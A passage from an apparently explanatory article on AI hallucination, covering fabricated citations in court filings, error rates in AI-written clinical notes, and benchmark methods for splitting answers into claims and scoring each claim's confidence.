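Pfefferkorn's cases come from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material hallucinated by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How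 to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

Charlotin sorts the errors by kind. In a copy of the database from January 2026, the 50 most recent decisions break down like this:

| Kind of error | Decisions (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Invented case | 47 |
| Real source misdescribed | 17 |
| False quotation | 10 |
| Case since overturned | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 50 because 22 of the decisions involved more than one kind. The entry for *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, from the federal court in Arizona, lists three invented cases, five false quotations and six misdescribed cases. A lawyer who checked only that each cited case existed would have caught the three invented cases but missed the other eleven errors.

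Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch in AI-assisted legal writing, so their prominence in the table doesn't show that they are by far the most common. An opponent who searches for an invented case finds nothing, while a misdescribed holding comes to light only if somebody reads the opinion and disagrees with the summary. The table also leaves out correct citations, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate per claim.

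The number of filings with unnoticed errors is also unknown. UNC Law Library's article reviews the cases and points out that they are only the ones where someone got caught and a court then reported it. Even reported cases are hard to count. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial research services, had attached warnings to 889 and 797 respectively.

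The number of new cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth as of late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doubts that hallucinations in court are a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

The growing use of AI gives that view some support. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Fewer cases alongside more use would suggest a lower error rate. But rulings can come months after the filings they concern, so some of this year's errors will surface only next year. A shift from invented cases to misdescribed ones would also reduce the count without making the filings more accurate. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check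 every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted filings, including filings that nobody complained about.

The missing denominator also affects who appears to be at fault. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This doesn't show that their lawyers use AI more carelessly than others, because small practices are a large part of the profession and have fewer people to check a draft.

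### From invented cases to invented holdings

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, was the first of these cases to become widely known. Lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's order, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of these decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, and ChatGPT said it was. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and the court asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty.

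Any search of a legal database before filing would have exposed the problem, but for a few days after the ruling it might not have, because the databases themselves contained the fake opinion. Castel had attached the text of the fake *Varghese* opinion to the order as an exhibit, with a watermark warning against citing it. According to UNC Law Library's article, both Westlaw and Lexis initially added the full text, with links to the citations inside it, and then replaced the text with an image.

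*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a legal brief that misrepresented real cases, so checking that the cases existed would not have caught the errors. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, complained to the court that the plaintiffs' brief quoted sentences no judge had written and relied on made-up points of law. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to having revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

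Each faulty passage claimed that the opinion contained certain words and that it stood for a certain point of law. Removing the quotation marks withdrew the first claim but left the second, which was also false. A single score for the citation could have hidden the second error. If the quotation and the legal point had each had a low score, the lawyer would at least have had a reason to open the opinion before deciding that the punctuation was the problem.

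Perhaps that's too hopeful, because the lawyer already had plenty of reasons to check. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Nobody both compared the brief with the opinions and acted on the result.

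The Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with a filing of this type in *Tolbert v. State*, also in January 2026. Charlotin's entry lists false quotations, a misdescribed case and a case that had been overturned, but no invented case. The court ordered the lawyer to send its opinion to the client and the state bar and to take further legal training. A tool that only checks whether cases exist would have flagged none of these errors.

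### A check for each kind of error

Hicks matches the mistakes that AI makes in legal work to the checks that catch them. The list below adapts that scheme and adds false quotations:

| Error | Claim that fails | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The case exists | Searching for the citation in a database of opinions |
| False quotation | The opinion contains these words | Searching the text of the opinion |
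| Misdescribed case | The opinion supports this point | Reading the opinion carefully |
| Overturned case | The decision is still good law | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
| Weak argument | Often no single claim | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The invented memo about *Marlow v. Tessaly Freight* contained the first three of these claims but not the fourth. A lawyer would also have to check the fourth, because a real case that says exactly what the memo reports may since have been overturned.

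Some checks take much more effort than others. Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, runs a free tool for looking up single citations and a service for developers that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million on record. Software can also search an opinion for a quoted sentence, but neither check can show whether the opinion supports the client.

When a false claim would cost 20, checking a claim with a score of 0.98 is worthwhile if the check costs less than 0.4. An automatic search costs almost nothing, so a firm should run it on every citation, regardless of score. Scores could be more useful for claims about what a case means, because checking each one takes a lawyer's time.

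Weak arguments are even harder to catch with claim scores. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes concede points that the client didn't need to give up, or drop strong arguments that earlier filings had made. Every sentence in such a brief might be true, so claim scores would not reveal the needless concessions or missing arguments to the lawyer.

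Courts make no allowance for how confident a lawyer or a tool was. Under federal Rule 11 and its Delaware counterpart, lawyers vouch for a filing when they sign it. In *Mavy*, a magistrate judge found that the lawyer had broken the federal rule by failing to verify the citations. The court later reversed all the sanctions, then reinstated two on other grounds. In *Leiske*, Vice Chancellor Lori W. Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm because of its safeguards.

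In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's article. Checking that an authority exists is easy to automate. The accuracy requirement plainly covers a wrong volume number, but whether it also covers a real case cited for a point it doesn't support may depend on how judges read "accurately".

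Courts can still excuse a careful lawyer's mistake. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's filing cited a non-existent Wisconsin case that had come from Bloomberg Law, an established research service. The federal court found the error inadvertent and denied sanctions, because relying on Bloomberg was neither reckless nor in bad faith. A judge would probably not be as lenient with a lawyer who skipped a check because a chatbot had given its own citation a confidence score of 0.98.

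A lawyer under such rules has to verify every authority. This is also the right choice under the decision rule when a false claim would do enough harm. Scores could not lawfully replace the check, but they could help the lawyer decide what to check first or which opinions to read twice.

### Clinical notes, sentence by sentence

With medical records, unlike court rulings, researchers can have clinicians mark every sentence of a note, including the correct ones. Tests of general health advice are rarely that detailed. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, according to OpenAI's card for the model. In this test, a grader compares each answer with a list of criteria for that case. OpenAI lowers the scores of long answers because they have more chances to meet the criteria. The score measures the quality of whole answers, so 64.7 does not mean that 35% of the statements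 were false.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 450 clinical notes from transcripts of consultations and counted hallucinations by sentence. Clinicians compared the notes with the transcripts, so a medically sound sentence still counted as a hallucination if nobody had said it in the consultation.

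Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The clinicians classed 84 of these as major, meaning that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. They also checked the consultation transcripts for omissions. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) should have been reflected in the notes but were left out, and 286 of these omissions were major.

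An average note had 29 sentences. If the hallucinations were scattered at random, about 35% of the notes contained at least one. The true figure can't be above 42%, since there were only 191 hallucinations in 450 notes. So a low rate per sentence goes with a substantial rate per document, as in OpenAI's figures. A doctor with a faulty note would typically have to find one bad sentence among nearly thirty good ones. Scores for individual claims ought to help most in this situation, provided the bad sentence gets a low score.

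The overall rate is not a reliable estimate for products now in use, because the models have changed since and the 450 notes came from 18 different set-ups. The researchers kept changing the instructions and the steps by which the model wrote the notes. They report that the better versions made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells software of this kind. The comparison with human notes still matters, because a doctor who rejects an AI-written note and writes one from memory will also make mistakes.

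Major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations in these notes, and a doctor who checked every sentence with a low confidence score would not find any of the omissions.

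## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The clinicians who marked hallucinations in medical notes could judge each sentence as written, but a system that scores claims must first identify the claims in an answer. To test the scores, researchers must then compare each claim with evidence to establish whether it is true.

### From an answer to a list of labelled claims

Most methods take roughly the same steps. For the invented memo about *Marlow v. Tessaly Freight*, they would go like this:

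1. **Select what can be checked.** The system keeps statements of fact and drops advice, opinions and fiction. The memo's first sentence, with the case and the quotation, stays. The second, "The holding supports our client", might go, because it could pass for an opinion.
2. **Restore missing context.** If the second sentence stays, "the holding" becomes "the holding in *Marlow v. Tessaly Freight*", and "our client" becomes the owner of the lost cargo.
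3. **Split.** The first sentence yields three claims, about the case's existence, its court and year, and the quotation.
4. **Retrieve evidence.** The system searches the web or a database of opinions for each claim.
5. **Label.** A person or a model reads what the search found and marks the claim as supported or not.

A tool that skips opinions in the first step would give the lawyer no score for the claim about the holding, which takes the most legal judgment to check.

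The approach goes back to FActScore, the 2023 study in which Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, proposed a list of atomic facts for each biography, and annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then used Wikipedia to label each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of an answer *y* is the share of its facts 𝒜 that the knowledge source *C* supports:

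$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C\text{ supports }a\,]$$

The average, excluding refusals, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web. Pairs of annotators independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed 96%, 90% and 88% of the time, respectively.

Those systems are long out of date, but the method's assumptions still matter. It assumes that the source settles every fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all facts are equally important. The last assumption is plainly wrong for a prescription, because the method would count an incorrect dose the same as an incorrect approval date.

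Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also had models retrieve Wikipedia passages and label the facts. For each of the three systems, the better of two automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human score. The scores can match even when individual labels are wrong, because a labeller that wrongly accepts ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others still gets the percentage exactly right. Such errors do little harm when ranking systems, but a test of claim-level confidence needs the individual labels to be right.

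### SAFE and its successors

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024, replacing Wikipedia with Google Search as the source for checking claims. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites vague references such as pronouns, drops claims that don't seem relevant, and searches for the rest. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the accompanying set of prompts, which covers 38 topics.

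Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found several faults in this method. The relevance check removed some claims that were worth checking, and the splitter produced trivial ones such as "3.2 is a number". The splitter also turned one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house weren't a museum, that one mistake would count as three false claims.

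Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, reads the neighbouring sentences and extracts only claims that someone could verify. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because the researchers left out its relevance check to save time and money.

SAFE's labelling step has a better reputation than its splitting step. Claimify's developers later reused SAFE's labelling instructions because the resulting labels had agreed strongly with those of human annotators. But according to Song and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had evaluated SAFE only on the FActScore biographies, so that agreement may not extend to legal or medical claims.

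VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure and runs it with GPT-5. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster successor, in which a small trained model extracts and labels all the claims in about one pass. *ElementCheck* (2026) reports that VeriFastScore's results correlate strongly with VeriScore's.

### Claimify and the problem of ambiguity

All of these methods produce claims even when the text has two possible readings. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which extracts claims from an ambiguous sentence only if the context makes one reading clear. For example, a sentence crediting AI with advances in "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made both advances or that each made one. If the surrounding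 text mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B saves farms water, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to match. If the context doesn't resolve the ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the model running it.

When Claimify adds context that a sentence only implied, it puts the addition in square brackets so a reader can see what the system inferred. Discarded sentences need marking too, because a clinician might otherwise assume that a sentence without a warning had passed the check.

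Metropolitansky and Larson tested four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. To measure coverage, they had a model break each sentence into elements and classify each element as verifiable or not. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements, of which "iconic" is unverifiable. A good splitter captures the numbers of stars and stripes and leaves out "iconic". A splitter that produced "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" would extract a claim from the sentence but lose both numbers.

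Researchers measured lost context by having a model write the fullest possible version of each claim, searching for evidence on both the short and full versions, and comparing the verdicts. Suppose a podcast about electric vehicles reports John Smith's support for government regulations, and the splitter outputs only "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation, which would make a true report look false. But a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount needs no added context, because only one court fits. Broadly, a claim fails this test if the missing context would change the verdict, or if the evidence for the short version doesn't support the full one.

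| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Elements handled correctly | Claims without harmful loss of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 76.9% | 78.4% |

DnD is another method that splits sentences and restores context in a single step. The third column uses evidence from Google.

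Claimify's clearest advantage is in coverage. Its claims missed about 12% of the verifiable elements, which would therefore get no score, while VeriScore's missed 44%. The methods barely differ on lost context, with about a fifth of each method's claims failing. Removing Claimify's step for resolving ambiguity did not significantly change this result, but it worsened coverage. Claimify's developers ran these tests themselves on one set of answers and used GPT-4o for most of the grading, though their manual checks of samples mostly agreed with its grades.

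### How splitting can change the meaning

Suppose an answer says, "Adults with healthy kidneys can take the full dose." If the splitter shortens this to "Adults can take the full dose," it turns a safe statement into a dangerous one. If the answer instead left out the condition about kidneys and the splitter added it, a false statement would receive a true claim's score.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) examines a related fault, in which the splitting model replaces something in the text with information from its training. The reader might then see a high score beside a sentence that is still wrong. This happened mostly when the instructions allowed the model to check facts against information from its training. With neutral instructions, it affected 0.2–0.5% of claims. That rate is low, but false claims are also rare in some current models' answers, so the fault could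 still matter.

Some statements cannot be verified by checking their parts separately. Song and colleagues give as an example the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Its parts can all be true while the link between them is false. But leaving such statements whole can also lead to errors. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to mark multi-part claims as supported when the evidence covered only some of the parts.

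Finer splitting removes that problem but loses more context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) deals with this conflict by checking the retrieved evidence against the full original claim. It also uses a separate label for evidence that seems to support a claim until one considers a missing condition. The advice about the full dose would need that label.

### True claims in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan built a set of misleading texts in which every event is true. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version puts her going out with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

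In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) made 1,303 such cases from correct summaries of books and television episodes. They had GPT-4o mini list the events in each summary, shuffled the list, and had the model write a new account in which each event followed from the one before. They called the result MontageLie, after the film technique. An evaluation method passes if it scores the correct summary above the reordered one.

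FActScore's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The best existing method, in which GPT-4o mini judged the whole text at once, reached 0.64. Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, reached 0.65. It checks the events individually and multiplies the share of true events by a score for their order, which is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If Amy's outing moves from last place to first and the other two events keep their order, two of the three pairs are reversed, so the order score is 1/3 even though all three events happened.

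GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do better at judging whole texts. But a stronger model wouldn't fix FActScore if it still checked each event in isolation, because the fault lies in how the method splits the text. "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John" is a false claim, but the splitter listed the two events separately and dropped the "after". The method could miss a similar error in a lawyer's summary of a dispute, such as saying that a warning letter came before a late delivery when it came after.

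### What the answer leaves out

Omissions are harder to repair because there is no text to split. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is nearly all accurate and describes her removal from the line of succession, but never explains how she was restored to it and became queen. Every claim could deserve a score of 0.99 and the reader would still miss the main event. Similarly, every claim in a drug summary could score highly even if the summary left out the drug's pregnancy warning.

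SAFE and VeriScore do reward completeness, but only by counting. If an answer has *S* supported claims out of *T*, and *K* is the number expected of a good answer, they combine two quantities:

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested. If *K* is 20, an answer with twenty true statements about a drug's history earns a perfect score, whether or not it includes the warning. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops this measure of completeness on the grounds that *K* is a poor estimate of how many claims an answer should contain.

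Padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims can also raise its score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, removed such claims from VeriScore's results. The share of claims counted as supported fell by 4–7 points for biographies and 11–15 points for general questions. Catching a missing warning requires a separate list of what the answer should contain. The clinicians who counted omissions in medical notes used the consultation transcripts for this.

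### Sentences or claims

A developer might prefer to score whole sentences, since splitting answers into claims causes so much trouble. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* graded the same answers by claim and by sentence. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences were. For GPT-4o, the figures were 79% and 53%.

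Sentences score lower than claims because one false claim makes a sentence incorrect, and these answers had about five claims per sentence. If errors were independent, only about 20% of Gemini's sentences would have been fully correct. The actual figure was 46%, which suggests that errors tend to occur in the same sentences, or that some claims overlap, as with Longwood House. The comparison isn't exact because the study excluded subjective claims but kept the sentences that contained them.

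Flagging individual claims instead of whole sentences can reduce how much a reader has to check. Suppose an answer has 25 claims spread evenly over five sentences. With Gemini's error rates and perfect flags, the reader would have to check about 13 claims if sentences were flagged, but seven if claims were flagged. However, five scores are easier to take in than 25, and a sentence keeps its original wording and place, while a claim from a splitter may be a paraphrase that the reader first has to find in the text.

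Claims are also easier to label consistently than sentences. When GPT-4o regraded samples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded, the two models agreed on 89–92% of claims but only 82–85% of sentences.

Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting an answer into claims has no natural end, since "California implemented a plastic bag ban" contains the claim "California exists". They also cite earlier work in which finer splitting didn't consistently improve fact-checking. A lawyer can sensibly stop splitting when one check settles the whole claim.

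### Errors that carry over into later tests

A good splitter makes few outright mistakes on simple factual text. *Fine-Grained* reports that two of its authors read 410 claims from 15 answers and found only one that misstated the answer. Another 13 needed more context, and three claims were missing from the lists. But the lists can vary between runs. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. Two lists can differ in wording and both be accurate, but a change in the list may also change the measured error rate.

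Labelling the claims is the weaker step. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore labels both the undecided and the contradicted claims "unsupported", so most claims with that label haven't been shown to be false. The labels also depend on which evidence is used. Amatya and colleagues found that checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about twenty percentage points.

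A labeller can give the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a false claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found the sentence that refutes the claim, and the model's written reasoning correctly rejected it, but the model then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

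This happened repeatedly. The system reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims that human annotators had settled, and for 33 of them it had retrieved all the evidence it needed. In 15 of those 33 the model did not reach a verdict, and in the other 18 a rule overturned its verdict. These figures come from one small model, but ten models from eight families showed both problems. When the system had to search full collections instead of a small set of relevant passages, its accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 points.

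Amatya and colleagues give the best indication of how such errors affect a test. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

Suppose a labeller with those error rates accepts 60 of the 100 claims in a test and rejects the other 40. About 72 of the claims are actually true. A perfect confidence method would score every true claim 1 and every false one 0, but measured against the faulty labels, it would have an expected calibration error of 0.16 instead of 0 and an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 1.

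Faulty labels can also make a method look better than it is. If the labelling model has learned the same misconception as the model under test, a falsehood can receive both a high score and the label "supported".

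## Benchmark tests of methods that score each claim

Once a system has split an answer into claims, it has to score each one. Researchers have tried five main kinds of score. Some use only the chatbot's text. Others need the model's word probabilities or internal calculations, which users of commercial chatbots mostly can't see. In benchmark tests, the better methods score true claims higher than false ones more often than not, but they make enough mistakes that a careful reader still has a lot to check.

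### Sampling agreement

To score a memo's claims by sampling agreement, a system has the model write the memo again several times. It then uses a small model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A claim *s* gets the average probability that the *m* new answers *y*₁ to *y*ₘ entail it:

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_{\text{entail}}(y_j,s)$$

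If six of ten new memos about *Marlow v. Tessaly Freight* clearly contain the quotation and the other four clearly don't, the quotation scores 0.6. The method works with any chatbot because it needs only text.

Another version averages the probability that a new answer does *not contradict* the claim. A memo that never mentions the quotation doesn't contradict it, so an invented quotation that appears in one memo out of ten could score close to 1 on this version but 0.1 on the first. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, by Bouchard and colleagues, found that entailment separated true claims from false ones better in all ten of its tests. However, entailment also gives a low score to a true detail if the model seldom mentions it.

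Bouchard and colleagues also tested a graph-based variant, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024. The system splits every answer into claims, merges the duplicates, and draws a graph that links each claim to the answers that entail it. Counting a claim's links just gives sampling agreement again, but other measures use the whole graph. One of the best, closeness centrality, is high when short paths connect a claim to everything else. With *m* answers and *n* distinct claims, it is:

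$$\text{closeness}(s)=\frac{m+2(n-1)}{\sum_{v\neq s}\text{dist}(s,v)}$$

Here dist is the number of links on the shortest path from the claim to another claim or an answer. The numerator is the smallest possible sum of these distances, because a claim found in every answer is one link from each answer and two links from every other claim.

Suppose all three new memos say that the case exists, two contain the quotation, and only the third adds that the carrier went bankrupt. Closeness, the graph measure, gives the three claims scores of 1, 0.64 and 0.54, while sampling agreement gives them 1, 0.67 and 0.33. Both methods rank the claims in the same order, but closeness gives the bankruptcy claim a much higher score.

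### A separate question for each claim

Farquhar and colleagues, whose work on arbitrary errors gave the field the measure called semantic entropy, adapted it to long answers by turning each claim into a question. To score the claim that the court decided *Marlow* in 2011, the system asks the model several times when the court decided it. It groups replies that mean the same thing and computes the entropy, where *q*ₖ is the share of replies in group *k*:

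$$H=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$$

If all six replies give 2011, the entropy is 0. If three give 2011 and three give 2009, the entropy is log 2, about 0.69, and the claim gets a low confidence score. Simpler versions average how well the first reply agrees with the others. Like sampling agreement, all these methods need only the text of the replies.

The simpler formula that Bouchard and colleagues use compares the replies with one another but not with the claim. If the memo said 2011 but the model replied 2009 every time, the claim would still get a high score.

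A more common problem is that many claims have no good question to test them. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Asking what Ryan's profession was invites several correct replies, since Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, and the variety looks like uncertainty. Asking who worked as an actor is worse, and asking whether Ryan was an actor gives away the answer. The original sentence listed all five professions, and "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" would have worked for the whole list. Farquhar and colleagues got better results partly because they split answers into larger pieces, each containing several claims.

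The quotation in the memo has the same problem. An opinion contains hundreds of sentences, so a model asked to quote one could give a different, accurate quotation each time.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a claim *C* gives a simple confidence score:

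$$\text{conf}(C)=\prod_{j\in C}P(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the word at position *j* and *x*₍<ⱼ₎ is everything before it. This product gives long claims low scores, so another common measure, perplexity, averages over the words instead. Anyone who runs an open model can see all these probabilities. Some commercial services return them, but only for a few of the most likely tokens.

A low probability doesn't always mean doubt about a fact. The model may be choosing between two synonyms, or between two different things to say next. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, designed a score that removes both of these, called claim-conditioned probability (CCP). An NLI model compares the text as written with versions in which each likely alternative replaces the chosen word. The score for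 the word is:

$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\text{total probability of words that keep the meaning}}{\text{total probability of words that keep or contradict it}}$$

Suppose the memo says "The court ruled for the shipper", and the model gave "shipper" a probability of 0.40, "sender" 0.20, "carrier" 0.15 and "second" 0.25, as in "for the second time". "Sender" means the same as "shipper" here, so their probabilities are added, giving 0.60. "Carrier" contradicts the claim, so it counts only towards the total, which is 0.75. "Second" would have started a different claim, so it is excluded. The CCP is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80, twice the raw probability of "shipper". A claim's score is the product of its words' CCPs, with function words such as "the" counted as 1.

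On English biographies by four models, CCP had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain product. On 100 hand-labelled claims by one of the models, Vicuna 13B, CCP scored 0.78, while FActScore's automatic checker, which could consult Wikipedia, scored 0.72. This is a striking result for a score that consults no source, but the sample is small and Vicuna 13B was a weak model even in 2024. On Arabic biographies by GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, CCP scored 0.56. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute this to how few of GPT-4's claims were false.

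Generating and scoring 100 biographies took 8% longer with CCP than with the plain product, or 3% longer with a smaller NLI model, not counting the time to split the text into claims.

### Classifiers that read the model's internal states

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect hallucinations from these numbers. It gives token *i* the score:

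$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

Here **h**ᵢ is the token's hidden state in a layer near the end of the model, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only **w** and *b*. In this case a high score means a likely hallucination. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model, which can change what the model writes.

The probes score entities such as names, dates and citations, and each entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. To get labels for training and testing, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each entity on the web. They tested this labelling by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

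The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Method | General factual prompts | Medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Probe with additions to the model | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The medical prompts came from HealthBench, which the probes had not seen in training. The strongest probe found about 70% of hallucinated entities when set to flag 10% of the rest. In a text with 100 entities, five of them hallucinated, it would flag three or four of the five and nine or ten of the other 95. Obeso and colleagues consider that too unreliable for high-stakes use. They also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score crossed a limit, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct answers.

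Scoring entities also misses an important kind of error, in which the entities are correct but the relation between them is false. For example, a brief may get every name and date right but cite a real case for a point that the case doesn't support.

Reading hidden states requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. However, a probe trained on one model could also judge text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A law firm could therefore use an open model and its probe to check a memo written by a closed model. This may not work as well on text from a leading commercial model, because all the probes did worse on text from larger models, and the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters.

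### Asking the model

The most direct method is to ask the model to score a claim. In Bouchard and colleagues' version, the model receives the original question and one claim, then picks one of six phrases ranging from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)".

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a September 2026 audit by Meyer and colleagues, tested stated confidence in two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each answered the same 99 trivia questions. The answers were so short that each amounted to a single claim. The auditors compared a score given along with the answer, a score requested afterwards, and agreement with three new answers:

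| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three new answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Sampling agreement did worst partly because three samples allow only four possible scores, which leaves many right and wrong answers tied. The models also repeated some of their mistakes. All three new answers gave the same error for four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight.

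These AUROCs are based on 17 mistakes in total, so they could easily change. The audit's evidence on wording depends less on the number of mistakes. Meyer and colleagues kept every answer fixed and requested its score again in two other ways. They asked once for the chance that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and once for the chance that it was *incorrect*, which they subtracted from one. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. At that rate, rephrasing the request would switch one to three claims in a 35-claim memo between "accept" and "check".

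No single wording was best for every model. Asking on the 0-to-100 scale raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927. A developer can keep the scores steady by always using the same prompt, but needs labelled data for each model to know whether that prompt is a good one.

The audit's biography test had only five false claims. The AUROC was 0.88, and one of the false claims had a score of at least 0.9.

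### Training models to state better scores

Anyone with access to a model's weights can try to train it to state more accurate scores. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. Their model writes a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. If *c* is the score rescaled to between 0 and 1, and *f* is how factually correct the sentence is on the same scale, the reward depends on:

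$$f\log c+(1-f)\log(1-c)$$

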